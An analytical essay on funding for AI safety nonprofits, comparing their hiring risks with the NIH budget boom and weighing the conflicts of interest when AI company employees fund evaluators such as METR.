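US biomedical research has already had a boom of this kind. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. The size and speed of the increase surprised scientists, so *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* treats it as a shock in its analysis of postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate.

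The money very likely created jobs. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* compares estimates of biomedical employment with NIH spending a year earlier and finds that they moved together. This doesn't prove that the spending created the jobs, since the biotech industry was growing too. Because a doctorate takes years, US universities couldn't train new scientists fast enough, and many of the new postdocs had trained abroad.

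Permanent faculty jobs did not increase along with the postdocs. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that medical schools had 48 percent more faculty with PhDs at the 2004 peak than in 1993, but that count begins five years before the doubling and includes people whose salaries may have depended on grants.

Problems began when the budget stopped growing. The number of PhD faculty at medical schools fell by 1 percent between 2004 and 2006, and many schools later froze hiring. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* reports that by the end of the doubling, institutions and their workforce had grown so much that demand for grants far exceeded the money available. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* reports that the success rate for grants proposed by researchers fell from about 30 percent in 2000 to about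 15 percent some 15 years later.

The boom was only partly to blame. NIH shifted some money from research grants to contracts and its own laboratories, and the 2008 recession and the federal budget cuts of 2013 made things worse. A success rate can also fall because people send in more applications, so a halved success rate doesn't mean the number of jobs halved.

*The writing on the wall* places much of the blame on the institutions themselves. They had become used to growth because the NIH budget rose by about 9 percent a year from 1970 to 1998, before the doubling. They competed by hiring more investigators, building more laboratories and making more salaries depend on NIH grants. This is an interpretation, not a measured effect, but AI safety employers would run a very similar risk if they all hired early because they expected the same donations.

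The comparison has limits. NIH had to spend each year's budget within the year, while private donors can save money in good years to spend in bad ones. AI safety is also a far smaller field. And many scientists could find work outside academia. Among the elite fellows who began postdocs between 1992 and 1994, more ended up in industry than in tenure-track research jobs at universities. AI companies could similarly hire many technical researchers who lost nonprofit jobs, though they would probably have less use for people who run student programs.

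A shortage can develop even if funding doesn't fall. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to grow about sixfold in two years. If they then stayed at $1 billion a year, groups that had planned for another doubling would have too little money. The two-year grants to Redwood Research and Kairos will probably run out in 2028, and Epoch AI's three-year grant in 2029. Groups seeking several of the field's largest renewals will therefore compete for money within a year or so of each other.

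### What happened when grants were late

Biomedical laboratories also cut spending on staff when grant money arrives late. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, studied laboratories whose NIH grants had a gap before renewal. From three months before the gap to a year after it, the laboratories cut their spending by 50 percent overall, and by more than 90 percent in the worst month. Most of the cut came from payments to employees. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

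*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) compared employees of laboratories that had only one R01, a type of NIH research grant, with employees of laboratories that had several. After an interruption in funding, relative earnings fell by 20 percent for people in single-grant laboratories. In laboratories with several grants, the estimated effect on earnings and employment was zero. The harm was limited to people who weren't faculty.

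Gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. The paper attributes this to universities and lead researchers being unable to cover even a short gap. This suggests that a group can't count on keeping its staff while it waits for new funding. To keep people, an employer needs spare money on the day the grant ends, because an emergency grant a few months later may come after they have left.

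AI safety nonprofits are probably better off than the single-grant laboratories, because some, such as Redwood Research, have had large savings. However, their staff might leave sooner, because they may find other jobs more easily than laboratory technicians can.

All the R01 grants came from the same funder, but laboratories with several were still safe from delays, presumably because their grants rarely ended at the same time. These laboratories may also have been larger and better managed, which could explain part of the difference. An AI safety group could get some of the same protection from Coefficient Giving alone by asking for two grants that end a year apart instead of a single grant. That would not help if Coefficient Giving ran out of money.

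### What each protection would have done in November 2022

Suppose a group had 25 employees at the start of November 2022, including five it had just hired, and each employee cost $200,000 a year in total. It had $2 million in the bank from other donors and was waiting for another $2 million that the FTX Future Fund had committed. When that commitment failed, the group had enough money to last less than five months. The table adds one protection at a time and assumes that the group lays nobody off.

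| Protection | Main cost | Runway after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | None until something goes wrong | 4.8 months |
| An extra $2 million in reserve | Ten people's work for a year | 9.6 months |
| Another funder had already paid half the missing money | More applications and reports | 7.2 months |
| The five hires wait until the money arrives | Later work, and some lost candidates | 6 months |
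| The five hires have three-month contracts | Harder recruitment | 5.3 months |
| The Future Fund had promised three years of money | Little for the employer | 4.8 months |

An ordinary grant from Open Philanthropy would have taken two to four months, plus up to two more because of its pause on new commitments. A group with 4.8 months of funding left might have run out before the grant arrived. A group that had waited to hire could just about have lasted, and one with the reserve would have had time to apply to a second funder if Open Philanthropy turned it down.

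The reserve helps most, but only if the group can safely spend it. FTX money would have been a poor reserve because of the risk of clawback. Reserves are also hard to build, because a group has to persuade donors to pay for something other than immediate work, and restricted grants usually can't go into savings. Interest offsets only a little of the cost.

Having several funders would have helped less than the table suggests, because the others were also under pressure that year. Shorb, the director of Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The next step is to find funders whose money comes from different sources. A government grant, like those from the UK's Alignment Project, may do more to secure a payroll than an equally large gift from another AI shareholder, even if the application takes longer.

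A multi-year grant is only as reliable as its funder. A three-year promise from the Future Fund became worthless, whereas Open Philanthropy honored its commitments throughout its pause. If Open Philanthropy had promised the group $2 million for November 2023, the group would still have needed to find money or cut staff before then, but it could have planned to keep ten people for two years instead of wondering whether it would survive.

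Fixed-term contracts save the employer little in this example, and they move much of the risk to the employee. The biomedical boom relied heavily on temporary jobs, and people outside the faculty lost income when grants were late. Such contracts are fair for a project with a natural end, as long as the employer is open about the funding. They are a poor way to recruit experienced managers, who usually have safer offers.

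Waiting to hire costs much less than building a reserve, and a group can do it selectively, for example by hiring an operations lead now and making research offers only after the money has arrived. If Coefficient Giving wants faster growth than that, it is better able than its grantees to take the risk, and it can do so by committing several years of salaries in advance. It has already done this for Epoch AI with a $68 million renewal, more than double what it had given Epoch over the previous four years.

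## Accepting money from the staff of AI companies

Gifts from AI company employees could make nonprofits less reliant on Coefficient Giving. But some of these nonprofits assess the safety of the donors' employers, and those assessments are less convincing if the companies' staff help pay the assessors' salaries. Holden Karnofsky, who once helped run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged the problem. According to Transformer, he led work on a policy that bars Anthropic's outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. He also wrote that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews.

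### Companies, executives, employees and pooled funds

An AI company can put more pressure on a nonprofit than any other donor in the industry because it can withdraw both its funding and access to unreleased models and internal records. Losing that access would hurt even an evaluator that takes no cash. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the published version, but METR acknowledges that the project wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

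Executives have much of the same power, since they help decide who gets access and how the company responds to bad findings. They also have more to lose than other staff. If a damaging report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent from the listing price, a co-founder with 240 million shares would lose about $200 million on paper, while an employee with $5 million of shares would lose $50,000.

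Ordinary employees usually can't cut off an evaluator's access, and few nonprofits would notice if one employee stopped giving. But a few hundred colleagues might all stop after the same critical report. Anthropic's matching scheme also makes employee money hard to separate from company money, since up to three-quarters of a matched gift can be shares added by the company. A nonprofit that accepts money from employees but not from the company has to decide whether to take the match.

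A pooled fund collects gifts from many donors, and its own staff choose the recipients. Contributors can't reward or punish a particular nonprofit unless the fund lets them direct their gifts. But the fund's staff may avoid grants that would annoy contributors, because they want those people to give again.

A nonprofit can also gain a financial stake in a company's success without anyone pressuring it. Suppose an evaluator expects $5 million next year from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares, and who give in proportion to the share price. A report that lowered the price by 10 percent would cost the evaluator $500,000. The donors could solve this by selling the shares before they promise the money, but pooling their gifts wouldn't solve it.

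### What nonprofits accept

METR has tightened its rules as its work with companies has grown. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It added that it was generally stricter in practice and had turned down some donations. By late 2026, METR refused all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees" (frontier companies build the most capable models).

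| Organization | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses cash, accepts free use of models | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses money from frontier companies | Refuses for now |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment for work | No rule in its funding policy |
| Apollo Research | Charges for evaluations, refuses other grants from the same companies | No rule in its published norms |
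| AVERI | None among the funders it has named | Accepts from non-executives |

In March 2026, Transformer found no published policy at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI on donations from AI company employees. MIRI is a research institute that wants to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. The three nonprofits may still decide case by case, but a donor or job applicant can't tell in advance which donations they would refuse.

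FAR.AI publishes rules on contract work. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI sometimes signs agreements that prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, but it won't give up its freedom to comment on public models.

Epoch AI's funding page lists no AI company among its donors of $70,000 or more, but xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all been clients. When it chooses clients, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small stake in the industry.

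Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows why disclosure matters. OpenAI paid for the project, but Epoch AI disclosed this only to contributors who explicitly asked. Epoch AI calls this a mistake in *What is Epoch* and promises to tell all contributors in future and to name the funders when it releases a benchmark.

Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, thinks evaluators should normally charge a fair market price, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result. A fee probably creates a weaker sense of obligation than a gift, since the company gets work of equal value in return. But a client who dislikes the findings can hire someone else next time. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled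 or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

The Tarbell Center has the simplest reason to refuse this money, because it funds journalists who report on these companies. Its policy hasn't prevented suspicion, though. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* raised the opposite concern, that funders worried about AI, including Coefficient Giving, were supporting reporters at outlets such as Time and Bloomberg.

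### How employee gifts could change hiring

Employee gifts could change which jobs nonprofits offer, even if no donor asks them for anything. Most Anthropic employees think that building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others, so they will tend to fund research that makes models safer and tests that help companies manage risk, and few are likely to fund a campaign to shut down their employer.

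Nonprofits would then adapt their hiring. A director who knows that donors like technical research may advertise for two more researchers instead of a lobbyist to push for binding limits on AI companies. Job seekers would learn the skills employers want, and after a few years fewer of them would have campaigning experience.

Critics of the companies could lose influence without losing any jobs. Suppose a field has 1,000 jobs, 50 of them at groups that want to halt AI development. New donors then pay for 500 more jobs, only five of them at those groups. The groups would have 10 percent more jobs than before, but their share of the field would fall from 5 percent to 3.7 percent.

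Holly Elmore thinks this bias already affects the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. She is the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving does have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz and Tuna owned Anthropic shares until 2025.

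But those ties don't show why Coefficient Giving made a particular decision. It rejects many proposals, and its staff may think PauseAI US's approach won't work. Outsiders could test the charge better if they knew how Coefficient Giving had judged groups that criticize AI companies but don't call for a pause. If it funded those groups readily, disagreement about strategy would be the more likely explanation.

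A related worry is that the donors and the nonprofits already think alike. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to giving people with that outlook so much more money to direct. If donors fund people who share their assumptions, they may all miss the same mistakes.

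Refusing the gifts wouldn't remove this problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's supporters could fairly reply that hardly anyone understands AI models well without having worked alongside the people who build them. But METR could still assign evaluations of Anthropic to staff who have no close friends there.

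The field is also less united than the worry about groupthink suggests. Nolan describes an open break between Anthropic and some prominent safety researchers before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that sets safety standards, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, a former Anthropic researcher joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

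### The case for accepting employee gifts

Employees don't always agree with their employers, and some want more outside scrutiny. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said that the AI company staff who give to AVERI "would love to see more accountability" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Brundage has an interest in describing these donors favorably, but AVERI wants outsiders to audit the companies, so giving to it would be an unlikely way to please an employer.

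Political donations offer some independent evidence that AI company employees don't always share their executives' aims. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees' political giving was closer to Anthropic's side than to their own executives' giving. So a nonprofit that treats every gift from an OpenAI employee as a gift from OpenAI would often be wrong about what the donor wants.

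This evidence is much less reassuring about Anthropic. By March, its employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians, and a group that Anthropic funds had also backed at least two of them. People with similar views may have chosen to work there, rather than being influenced by the company. Either way, Anthropic's staff and management seem to want many of the same things, so accepting money from the staff but not the company protects an evaluator less.

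Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if AI company employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than other causes. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Employees could act on both views by mostly funding research and training, and leaving other donors to fund scrutiny of their employers.

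Employees can also give through an adviser such as Longview or Astralis, which makes it harder for a donor to reward a favorable report. But if hundreds of employees follow the same few advisers, those advisers will decide which jobs exist. Coefficient Giving would make this worse by advising them, since it already dominates the field.

### An evaluator offered $6 million

The hardest case is a pooled fund that offers money to an evaluator. Suppose a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models has 25 staff and spends $10 million a year, or $400,000 per person. A pooled fund offers it another $6 million a year, enough for 15 more people. Anthropic employees gave 80 percent of the fund's money, but the fund's managers chose the evaluator without consulting them.

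In effect, Anthropic employees would provide $4.8 million, or 30 percent, of the evaluator's new $16 million budget. METR's old limit of less than half would have allowed this. METR's current wording might allow it too, because no employee directed the gift and METR takes money from pooled funds such as Longview's. A rule about who directs the money doesn't address the risk that the fund will stop giving.

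Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a better test: evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially. If the fund withdrew after a harsh report, the evaluator would have to find $6 million or dismiss 15 of its 40 staff. Its director would therefore find it hard to ignore the fund's contributors, even if none of them ever contacted the evaluator. The evaluator should refuse the offer as it stands.

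Some changes would make the gift safer. If the evaluator accepted only $800,000 a year, it could hire two people and would risk only their jobs. If the fund paid $18 million at the start for three years, it couldn't punish the evaluator before the renewal for anything it published. And if employees of four rival companies supplied equal shares of that 80 percent, Anthropic's staff would account for only $1.2 million a year, or 7.5 percent of the budget.

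Spending the gift only on tests of other companies would help less, because the evaluator could move its unrestricted money to the Anthropic work, which the gift would then indirectly fund.

The managers also have to be independent of the donors in practice. Coefficient Giving funded a program at RAND, a large research organization, and that program has given METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. A pooled fund could avoid similar suspicion by publishing the names of its largest contributors and its rules for choosing grantees.

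Existing standards don't require enough disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations that evaluate AI or work on evaluation methods. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them are closely tied to the industry through donors and former staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman's December 2026 follow-up, criticizes the Forum's independence standard for letting evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Rules about donations also wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of getting access again or a better-paid job at the company, a risk the follow-up points out.

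### What refusal costs in jobs

METR has grown quickly without money from AI company staff. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* page reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, nearly nine times what it spent in 2024. METR had about 35 employees in September, according to Gyges. At $400,000 a year each, the commitments could pay all of them for five years. METR's *June 2026 progress report* partly credits its donors for its recent hires.

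Less famous groups may lose more by refusing donations from AI company employees. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. The $5.5 million shortfall equalled the budget for about six of those posts. AVERI hasn't said how much came from AI company employees. If they gave a tenth of the money raised, refusing it would have widened the shortfall by a little less than one post.

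A group that turns down $2 million a year gives up five jobs at $400,000 each, unless another donor replaces the money. A group that caps Good Ventures' share of its budget at half could lose ten jobs.

Refusing gifts from AI company staff can also protect jobs that depend on access to those companies. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, and a group that relied heavily on gifts from Anthropic's staff might not qualify. However, rules about evaluators' financial interests could make recruiting harder. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for an evaluator with such a rule may be unable to sell most of their shares until spring 2027, and would have to work on evaluating other companies until then.

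Groups that research alignment or train newcomers could accept employee gifts with the least conflict of interest, so they would probably grow fastest. The gifts could also help evaluators. Suppose employees give $5 million to an alignment group, and Coefficient Giving moves $4 million of its own support from that group to an evaluator. The evaluator can hire ten people without taking employee money, and the alignment group still gains $1 million.

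Groups that campaign against AI companies would probably gain the least. Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI to receive little of the Anthropic money, and they would benefit from a shift in Coefficient Giving's grants only if Coefficient Giving wanted to fund them. To hire many more people, these groups would probably need large donors who share their aims and have no ties to the AI companies.
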